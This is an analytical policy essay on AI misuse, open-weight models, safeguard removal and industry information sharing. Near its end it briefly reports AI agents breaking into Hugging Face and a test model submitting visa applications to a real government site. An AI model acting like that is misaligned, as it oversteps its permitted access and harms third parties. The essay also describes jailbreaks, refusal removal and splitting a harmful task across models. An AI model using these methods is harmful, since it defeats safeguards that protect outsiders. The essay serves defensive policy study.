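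Test scores may also overstate how capable open-weight models are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open-weight models with similar scores. The time open-weight models have taken to catch up so far may also be a poor guide to how soon they will match the largest recent advances. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026, is about seven months ahead of the trend in building attacks on software.

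### Where a weaker model is good enough

The delay matters most for tasks at which a slightly weaker model fails completely. In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to release Kimi K3's weights, the British and American institutes jointly tested the model (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test covered 41 recent flaws in the software that Chrome uses to run web programs. Another simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

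| | Kimi K3 | Most capable US closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome flaws turned into attacks that take over the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the last column shows what an abuser could do after getting past all of them. Someone who moved from the best of those models to Kimi K3 would complete the network attack about one-seventh as often. Repeated attempts would narrow the difference, since ten tries at 10% each give a 65% chance of at least one success. But the simulation had no defenders, and on a real network a failed attempt may alert the victim.

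A result like 0 of 41 can go out of date within months. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers reported in October that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. A fix shows where the flaw is, so this was probably easier than finding a new flaw.

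People who look for new software flaws also compete with defenders. Software companies can search their own code with the best closed models, so an abuser with a weaker model has to find something that a stronger one missed. A scam message only has to fool its reader, and last year's model may do that as well as the newest. No published study seems to compare open-weight and closed models at writing scams, but weak models can already do many other harmful tasks. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. With a simple jailbreak, most scored above 80% on the requests about chemical and biological weapons and cybercrime.

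Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual images of children, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A closed provider that blocks such images stops its own model from being used to make them, but probably does little to reduce the total number made.

Open-weight models can also do about as well as closed ones in professional work. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared models on turning reports about hackers into rules for detecting them. The best open-weight and closed models scored within 0.04 of each other on every measure, on scales from 0 to 1.

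### Versions with the safeguards removed

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains why an open-weight model's safeguards are easier to remove. A model learns to refuse requests through training, and anyone who has its parameters can undo this with further training. Users can also delete code that blocks harmful requests. The developer cannot monitor how people use the model, recall it or make them install a safer version. Websites that host models can take copies down, which stops many casual users, but anyone with a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere.

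Sometimes a model's safeguards are too weak to need removing. AISI's testers found that safeguards hardly interfered with their hacking tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few more attempts.

Modified versions are also easy to find. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models with their safeguards removed. The researchers used an AI model to sort 17,727 candidates, and it linked 12,360 to the removal of safeguards. Of these, 3,471 were original modified models, and the rest included compressed copies, mixtures of several models and training datasets. The counts are of pages on the site, so the same model can appear many times. The researchers also found 1,643 applications on the software-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend such models.

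Download counts would not show how many people misuse these models. One person may download the same model several times, or download ten models and use none, while a seller may serve thousands of customers from one copy. People also have legitimate reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse, as Hugging Face's staff did when they needed to analyse an attack. Downloads can at best show which versions are popular and whether interest is growing.

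Developers can make it harder to remove a model's refusals. Common removal tools find the pattern of internal activity that makes a model refuse, then delete it. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) describes a way to add a decoy pattern, which the tools delete instead. Against one automatic tool, this cut the success rate of harmful requests to a small Llama model from 88.7% to 18%. An attacker who adapted to the defence could still reach 65%, and the tests did not include attackers who retrain the model.

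Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may work better than adding defences later. Bengio and colleagues report that it can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining, though the model may also lose useful knowledge. A model that never learned the material remains bad at the task even after somebody removes its refusals.

### Tasks divided between models

An abuser can combine a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak one that complies. In a method that Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt described in 2024, the abuser splits a harmful task into questions that look harmless, asks the strong model those questions and has the weak model put the answers together. The strong model may never receive a request that its developer would want it to refuse.

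Brown and colleagues tested this strategy. They needed questions that weak models could not answer and that strong models could answer but would refuse. An AI model wrote 4,800 candidates, and the researchers kept those that Claude models refused, weak models usually got wrong, and several permissive strong models answered the same way. This left fifty biology questions and some on hacking. The researchers then compared asking directly, using several jailbreaks, and dividing the task between a strong model and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that did little better than guessing on its own.

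| Strong model | Correct when asked directly | Correct with the best jailbreak | Correct when the task was divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |

Dividing the task made the most difference with GPT-5, which refused most often. It answered about 1% of the original questions but 48% of the harmless-looking ones derived from them. All four models are old, and with only fifty questions, differences of a few percentage points mean little. The questions were also multiple-choice, and answering half of them correctly is much easier than making a weapon.

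The results weaken the idea that a regulator can judge each provider alone. GPT-5 scored 1% on direct requests and Qwen2.5-7B alone produced guesswork, but together they scored 51%, which separate tests of the two models would not have revealed. The danger from a guarded model therefore depends partly on which other models exist, and it can change after the provider has finished testing.

As in the Mexican break-ins, a block at one model can make the other model less useful too. If the strong model's provider recognises the pattern and bans the account, the weak model goes back to guessing. Brown and colleagues suggest that providers examine a user's requests over time instead of one by one. They found this promising, but it requires the provider to know which requests come from the same person. If an abuser spread the questions over several companies, each would see only a few innocent-looking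 requests.

### The marginal-risk argument

If abusers can get the same help elsewhere, a safeguard seems to achieve nothing. People usually make this argument about releasing open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues define a release's *marginal risk* as how much it increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. By the same reasoning, a safeguard is valuable only to the extent that it prevents harm that abusers could not do by other means. In June, Uren (2026) concluded in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models had made the argument about restricting Mythos irrelevant.

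A provider may reason that its safeguards are pointless because abusers will switch to another model. This is sound for a single provider if switching is free and the other model is just as good, but it leads to a bad result when every provider relies on it. Suppose 100 abusers can use either of two equally good models, and neither has safeguards. Adding safeguards to only one model would prevent nothing, so each provider can correctly claim that its own would make no difference. Yet safeguards on both would stop all 100. This argument for safeguards on both models does not help if one of them is open-weight.

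Bengio and colleagues raise a related problem with judging releases one at a time. Ten releases that each increase the risk by 5% may look acceptable individually, but together they increase it by 63%.

A safeguard can also be worthwhile because it delays misuse. If a blocked kind of misuse would cause 10 units of harm a month, and open-weight models need six months to catch up, the safeguard prevents up to 60 units. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the time between two models' releases from the time a particular attacker needs to switch. Switching may take additional weeks for someone who has to set up new software, but almost no time for someone who already uses both models.

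Cost is a weak reason to expect blocked abusers not to switch models, because open-weight models are often cheaper. AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. At list prices, a task cost $15.17 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In another pair, it cost $12.50 with the older Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A blocked abuser might therefore save money by switching, once the new model is running.

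Monitoring is a better reason to treat the two kinds of model differently. Nobody can monitor or ban people who run a model on their own computers, so releasing the weights of an equally capable model still adds risk. For the same reason, driving abusers off a monitored service can increase total harm, as in the earlier example of the fraudster who switches to an open-weight model.

Open-weight models also help defenders. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

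### A head start for defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to work out what a temporary lead is worth. In the game, an AI company has a new model that is good at finding software flaws. It can release the model to everyone at once, give it to defenders some weeks before attackers, or keep it from both. Anyone without the new model uses the previous one.

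Defenders then try to fix each flaw before attackers can exploit it. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and release a fix, which 11% of users install each week. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an attack, or work backwards from the defender's fix. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on the AI model it uses. Once the attack works, the attacker can use it every week against users who have not installed the fix.

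With Mythos Preview, for example, an attacker has a 31% chance each week of finding a flaw and, after finding it, a 26% chance each week of building the attack. The two steps take an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks. The same calculation with the paper's other rates gives the following times for a single flaw. These times exclude attacks that start from the fix.

| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Weeks until the fix goes out | Weeks until the attack works |
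|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 34.7 | 39.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 10.2 | 11.7 |

Better models speed up both the attacker and the defender, but they help the attacker more. Landolt and colleagues say the attacker is faster whenever both sides have the same model, but by their own rates the defender is faster when both have GPT-4o. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, the fix usually comes first.

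The full game gives a similar result. It measures losses in units of the damage from a week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has fixed. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent, but the defenders' losses fall only slightly, from 13.79 to 13.22. If defenders have Mythos Preview and attackers have to stay with Opus 4.6, losses fall to 9.47. Protection depends on the gap between the two sides' models, and withholding the new model from everyone doesn't create one.

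The company also loses money while it holds the model back. Landolt and colleagues set this loss at 0.05 units a week. At that rate, the best head start with two flaws to fix is 24 weeks, which reduces losses by 3.48 units and costs the company 1.20. Anthropic gave defenders such a head start with Mythos Preview, and Mozilla used its early access to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox.

The 24-week figure is very uncertain. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start is 12 weeks. The success rates are estimates from five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, and the penalty for waiting is an assumption. The case for some head start is stronger, since giving one was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations that varied the success rates.

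The game also assumes that attackers have nothing better than the previous model until the company releases the new one. That can be true only until open-weight models catch up. The 24-week head start is about five and a half months, slightly less than the delay of six to seven months that Barry found for hacking. If open-weight models caught up in four months, attackers would have an equally good model for roughly the last seven weeks of the head start.

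A safeguard can give defenders the same lead without delaying the release if it blocks attackers but not defenders. A filter that blocks both gives defenders no lead, and it can leave them behind if attackers switch to an open-weight model first.

The lead helps most when defenders can use it to make a lasting repair, such as a software fix that continues to protect people after attackers catch up. Scams have no similar fix, so a safeguard against them prevents harm only until abusers have another model that is good enough.

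## What providers and attackers can see of each other's protection

An abuser who wants to move to a less protected model must first find out which one that is. Providers, in turn, decide how much to spend on safeguards while knowing little about the misuse their competitors face. More openness would help both providers and abusers. A public ranking of safeguards might persuade a careless company to improve, but until it does, abusers can use the ranking to find that company's model.

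### Pig farmers who can see their neighbours

The most direct evidence of how neighbours respond to such information comes from computer games about pig farming. In *Decision-making in livestock biosecurity practices amidst environmental and social uncertainty*, Merrill, Koliba and colleagues (2019) recruited 110 people, mostly students, to play one of these games. Each player ran one farm, the computer ran 49 others, and an airborne disease spread between them. In each of 11 months, the player could buy another level of protection for 10,000 game dollars. The three levels cut the chance of infection by 10%, 40% and 90%, but players knew only that higher levels worked better. A healthy herd earned 35,000 at the end of the year, and an infection cost about 31,200 on average.

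In each round, players had full, partial or no information about disease on the other farms, and full, partial or no information about those farms' protection. Each player faced all nine combinations twice, once with well-protected neighbours and once with poorly protected ones, for a total of 18 rounds.

Merrill and colleagues scored protection from 0 to 1 by dividing the sum of a player's monthly levels by the highest sum possible. A player at levels 0, 1 and 2 in the first three months has 3 points out of a possible 6, for a score of 0.5.

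| Information about the other farms | Change in the index, compared with no information | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Partial, on disease | −0.023 | −0.050 to −0.001 |
| Full, on disease | +0.048 | +0.023 to +0.073 |
| Partial, on protection | −0.002 | −0.028 to +0.026 |
| Full, on protection | −0.049 | −0.082 to −0.019 |

In this game, players became more careful when they had full information about disease, and less careful by almost the same amount when they had full information about their neighbours' protection. A rule requiring farms to disclose both would have left average protection in the game roughly unchanged.

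The game shows what players did more clearly than why they did it. Merrill and colleagues doubt that the fall in protection was mainly due to free riding, in which players rely on well-protected neighbours to stop the disease, because protection also fell in rounds where the neighbours had hardly any. Free riding may still explain part of the fall, since there was weak evidence that players bought slightly more protection when they saw poorly protected neighbours. Merrill and colleagues suggest that players who could not see what others were doing bought extra protection to be safe. The same caution should have led players to buy more when they could not see the disease, but they bought less. Merrill and colleagues think these players hoped that farms of unknown status were healthy.

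Full information about disease led 38% of players to protect themselves clearly more and about 20% to protect themselves clearly less. With full information about protection, 7% protected themselves clearly more and 43% clearly less.

Full protection in this game cost 30,000 but would save at most 90% of 31,200, or about 28,100, even if infection was otherwise certain. Players who bought less after seeing their neighbours' protection were therefore better off on average. Money may also not have mattered much to the players, because 61 of the 110 earned so little that they received the guaranteed minimum of $15.

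*Using experimental gaming simulations to elicit risk mitigation behavioral strategies* (Clark, Merrill and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger game with more sensible payoffs, played online by 1,000 people. Each level of protection cost 1,000 game dollars, and an infection cost 25,000. When the disease spread easily, full protection turned an expected loss of about 1,700 into an expected gain of about 4,900. As before, players protected more when they could see which farms had the disease, averaging 1.40 on a scale with a maximum of 2.5, compared with 1.30 when they could not. They protected less when they could see their neighbours' protection, averaging 1.27 compared with 1.43 when they could not.

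Clark and colleagues also sorted the players by their habits. When neighbours' protection was hidden, 402 players were consistently cautious and 207 consistently took risks, compared with 322 and 290 when it was visible. The number of remaining players, who bought protection mainly when the disease spread easily, hardly changed. Clark and colleagues think free riding may play a part. They pooled rounds with well-protected and poorly protected neighbours, so their comparison can't settle the disagreement with the earlier paper.

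Students and online players may not behave like people who run farms, so Clark and colleagues recruited 50 people with knowledge of the industry at a pork trade show and compared them with 50 online players. The professionals scored 1.36 and the online players 1.41, and the test detected no difference. But with groups this small, the margin of error is about 0.27 either way, larger than either effect of information in the main experiment. *Emulating Agricultural Disease Management* (Clark, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) later analysed the professionals' play in rounds where players could pay to reveal the disease or protection at ten neighbouring farms. The professionals paid for this more often than the online players did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much protection they bought.

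### Attackers who can see the protection

In Bachrach and colleagues' model, the attacker targets whichever of two defenders has spent less on protection, whereas the disease in the farm disease games does not target the weakest farm. Each defender has 1 to lose, and spending s on protection cuts the chance that an attack succeeds to 1/(1 + s), whether the attack comes directly or spreads from the other defender.

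The contest to avoid being the weakest gets worse as more defenders join. When attacks cannot spread, average spending rises from 0.67 with two defenders to 0.94 with ten.

Bachrach and colleagues compare this with a random attack, in which they find that defenders buy too little protection. They don't cover an attacker who picks a target without seeing the protection, but their formulas can be used to work out that case. An unprotected defender who spends 0.01 makes a direct attack about 0.01 less likely to succeed. The attacker can't see that spending, so it doesn't affect the choice of target, and when the two defenders look the same, each can expect a direct attack half the time. The spending is then worth about 0.005, plus a little for attacks that spread from the other defender. The total is always less than the 0.01 spent, so neither defender buys any protection.

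| Chance that an attack spreads | Can the attacker see protection? | Average spending by each defender | Expected number of defenders hit | What each has left on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Yes | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 0.2 | No | 0 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | Yes | 0.41 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.8 | No | 0 | 1.80 | 0.10 |

Hiding the protection leaves the defenders better off in both cases, because they stop competing to look stronger than each other. At 0.8 they spend slightly too little, since each would have more left, 0.115, if both spent 0.11.

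Visible protection cuts the number of successful attacks by about a third, but for airlines or computer owners that gain is not worth what they spend competing to look secure. Most of the harm from AI misuse falls on outsiders, who benefit from this competition without paying for it. However, providers that bear little of the harm may not compete.

### Which AI safeguards an abuser can see

Bachrach and colleagues justify their assumption on the grounds that a hacker can test a computer's defences quickly and easily with standard software. Testing an AI model is often even easier, since an abuser can type a request and see whether the model refuses. This test reveals only safeguards that act immediately, so it doesn't detect a monitor that records suspicious requests for an investigator to read the following week.

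Hidden safeguards could protect other providers in the way that LoJack, a hidden tracking device, protected cars that didn't have it. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had LoJack, and abusers who suspect that any provider might be watching similarly have less reason to switch. But most abusers risk losing only an account, so the deterrent may be weak.

Suppose again that nine providers each block 95% of misuse, that a tenth blocks only 20%, and that 100 abusers want to use one of them. If the abusers know which provider is weakest, they all start there. If they don't, each starts with a random provider and tries another after every refusal. The table shows how many succeed, assuming each attempt is independent.

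| Providers that each abuser is willing to try | Weakest provider unknown | Weakest provider known | Weakest provider known, and it improves to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 80 | 5 |
| 3 | 35 | 82 | 14 |
| 10 | 87 | 87 | 40 |

Keeping a ranking of providers' protection secret is very effective against people who give up after one refusal, but it doesn't stop those who will try every provider. Publishing the ranking therefore does little harm where committed abusers are concerned, and it helps a lot if it embarrasses the weakest provider into catching up. With casual abusers, publishing is risky because the result depends on how fast that provider improves. If it improved only to blocking 60% of attempts, 40 of the one-try abusers would succeed, still three times as many as under secrecy.

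Secrecy is also hard to keep because people on criminal forums already tell each other which models to try, as the forum user Trim did in a guide. Withholding a ranking would mostly keep it from people who don't read such forums.

### What the public documents show

For AI companies, disease on a neighbouring farm corresponds to successful misuse at another company, or a jailbreak that works there, and the neighbour's protection corresponds to the strength of that company's safeguards. Most of the systematic public information is about the strength of safeguards.

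One source is the *system card*, a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, its risks and the tests it went through. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a committee of the US Congress by the head of the Frontier Model Forum, cites the card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview as evidence that the model was the first to complete every task in a widely used hacking test. System cards usually cover refusals and filters too. But each company chooses and runs its own tests, so a competitor that reads that a model refused 99% of harmful requests cannot tell whether its own model would have done better on the same requests.

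Leaderboards such as those of FAR.AI and Gray Swan solve that problem by running the same attacks on several companies' models. Competitors, customers, regulators and abusers can all read the published results, but these mainly show which models are easy to break. FAR.AI also gave the companies an unredacted report. Neither the rankings nor the report shows how many investigators a company employs, how quickly it bans people or how often banned people return.

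Information about neighbours' protection made players in the farm games less careful, but this doesn't establish that AI companies would react the same way or that publishing these documents is a mistake. The games never showed a player's own protection to anyone else, so nobody could be ashamed of a low score or lose customers over it. A leaderboard shows the protection of every company it covers, including the one reading it. This gives a company near the bottom a new reason to improve, while one at the top may decide that it can relax. The games provide no evidence about which response is stronger.

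### Abusers that a competitor has stopped

A provider would learn more from knowing how many abusers its competitors had stopped and whether those people were likely to move to its own service. Companies' published figures don't show this. Suppose one company bans 1,000 of the 2,000 abusive accounts on its service, and another bans 100 of 1,100. The first company has banned ten times as many accounts, but each still has 1,000 abusive accounts left. A rise in bans may mean that misuse is growing or that the company has become better at finding it.

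A provider that blocks misuse also cannot see much of the effect. It knows how many requests its filter refused, but some of those came from honest customers and others from one person trying 50 wordings. Someone who heard that the model was strict and never opened an account left no trace. The provider also doesn't know which of the people it blocked went to a competitor, so it couldn't share that information even if it wanted to.

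Companies could at least exchange information that helps them recognise the same person, such as payment details, internet addresses and characteristic wording. OpenAI's warning to Anthropic about the Kenyan political posts shows that this can work. But each such tip depends on someone deciding that a competitor should know. The industry has tried to make sharing more regular through an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum.

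### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023 as a non-profit industry body, and part of its task was to set up secure ways of sharing information about risks. On 28 March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to do so. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers three categories:

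- *Vulnerabilities*, meaning flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks.
- *Threats*, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. Members can share information about likely attackers, their methods and signs of their activity.
- *Capabilities of concern*, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons or advanced hacking.

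The Forum had already tried this informally. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published its reports on misuse, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

The categories mostly describe dangers, so they correspond to the information about disease in the farm games, which made players more careful. Members have also shared some information about protection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 lists improved safety procedures among the things they had exchanged, along with collections of jailbreaks. But a safety procedure differs from a score showing how well protected a neighbour is, because competitors can copy the procedure to protect themselves more easily. There is no obvious reason why that should make anyone complacent.

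The agreement covers information sharing, not incident reporting. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) explains the difference. Sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and relies on trust, while incident reporting goes from a company to an authority after a specific event, usually because the law requires it. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, according to its slides of the same title (2026). It considers voluntary channels better for near misses and early warnings that fall short of a formal incident.

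None of the three categories requires a member to tell the others how many people it has banned or what those people were trying to do. The agreement also focuses on threats to national security and public safety, so it does not clearly cover dating scams or political propaganda, which make up a good part of the published cases of AI misuse.

Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models and detecting attackers. These limits matter because a company that shares a jailbreak for its own model gives a competitor embarrassing information. The law is another obstacle to sharing, since agreements between competitors can break antitrust rules. In June 2026 Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

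### An extension to model copying

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors who copy their models. Two months later, Meserole told Congress that more clarity about this kind of copying would be especially valuable, so the companies may still have been unsure how much they could share.

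AI companies have clear reasons to cooperate against model copying. Copying harms the company that built the model, whereas scams and break-ins usually harm outsiders. The companies also face the same few copiers. When Anthropic bans a pool of fraudulent accounts, the operators have good reason to try OpenAI or Google next. Successful cooperation against copying would therefore be only modest evidence that the companies will share information as readily when the misuse harms outsiders.

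Warnings about model copying could still reduce misuse indirectly. Meserole argues that attackers of all kinds benefit when somebody openly releases a copied model, which lacks the original's safeguards. If he is right, a warning that stops one large copying campaign might prevent more misuse than thousands of individual bans.

### Who is outside

As of June 2026 the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI was not a member, although its Grok was the easiest to break of the four models FAR.AI compared in July. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu, whose models abusers also use, were not members either. Resellers and small platforms that pass requests on to larger companies are also outside the Forum, as are people who run open-weight models at home.

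Some of the providers likely to endanger others most never see the warnings. This is a problem for the view that one provider's protection helps the rest, because in the tipping models the party that endangers others most is the one to win over first. There are good reasons for leaving some of these providers out. A company can hardly share its methods for detecting model copying with the firms it accuses of copying, and a collection of working jailbreaks becomes more dangerous the more widely it is copied.

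In its February update, the Forum said it intended to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other leading AI developers. In May it was still working on this. Expansion could weaken the mutual trust that sharing depends on. Suppose a company loses 2 by writing up a jailbreak, and each other company gains 1 from reading it. With six members, the writer of each report loses 2 and the others gain 5 in total, so all of them benefit if everyone contributes. But a member would benefit even more by reading the reports and writing none. Six companies that deal with each other every month will notice if one of them does this, but sixty might not.

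### Newer channels

Most of the other arrangements under discussion are for reporting to authorities. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, examines an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require companies to routinely share the lessons of an incident with the rest of the industry. GovAI recommends requiring companies to do so. It also recommends that governments collect reports of near misses and try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

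In October 2026 a White House task force said AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put an official in charge of designing a process for reporting them to the government (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The demand came after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real government website. This case and the Hugging Face break-in were accidents involving the companies' own systems. A reporting process designed around such accidents may not collect much information about abusers, and reports to the government help competitors only if officials share them.

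The Forum warns that companies will share less with competitors if telling them about a problem can trigger a duty to report it to a regulator.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It is modeled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that it would reportedly set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, though its enforcement powers remain unclear. Competitors and regulators could learn from certified audits how good a company's safeguards are, without the details reaching abusers. System cards and public leaderboards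 don't do this well.

### Whether the sharing works

The evidence that the Forum's agreement has reduced misuse comes only from the Forum. Its February update says that the shared information has supported members' efforts to make their models safer, and its May brief says that it has led to concrete improvements. Neither document reports how many warnings were sent, how long members took to act on them or any example of an attack that a warning stopped. An earlier outside assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025), found it unclear how the agreement was implemented and used. The Forum has also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either harmless or dangerous work in biology and hacking.

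Membership in the agreement has not given every company strong safeguards. Google had been a member for more than a year when FAR.AI found its Gemini model far easier to break than the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. FAR.AI worked mostly from public material, so Gemini's weakness was probably not due to a lack of warning. A member that learns of a jailbreak still has to build a defense against it.

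The Forum could test its agreement without revealing anything dangerous. When a member shares a jailbreak, the Forum could record how often the jailbreak works on every other member's model that day and again three months later. It could run the same tests with similar jailbreaks that nobody had yet shared, to measure how much the models were improving anyway. If the shared jailbreaks stopped working sooner, the agreement would be part of the reason. The Forum could publish the result as a single average, which would not reveal anything about any one company to abusers.
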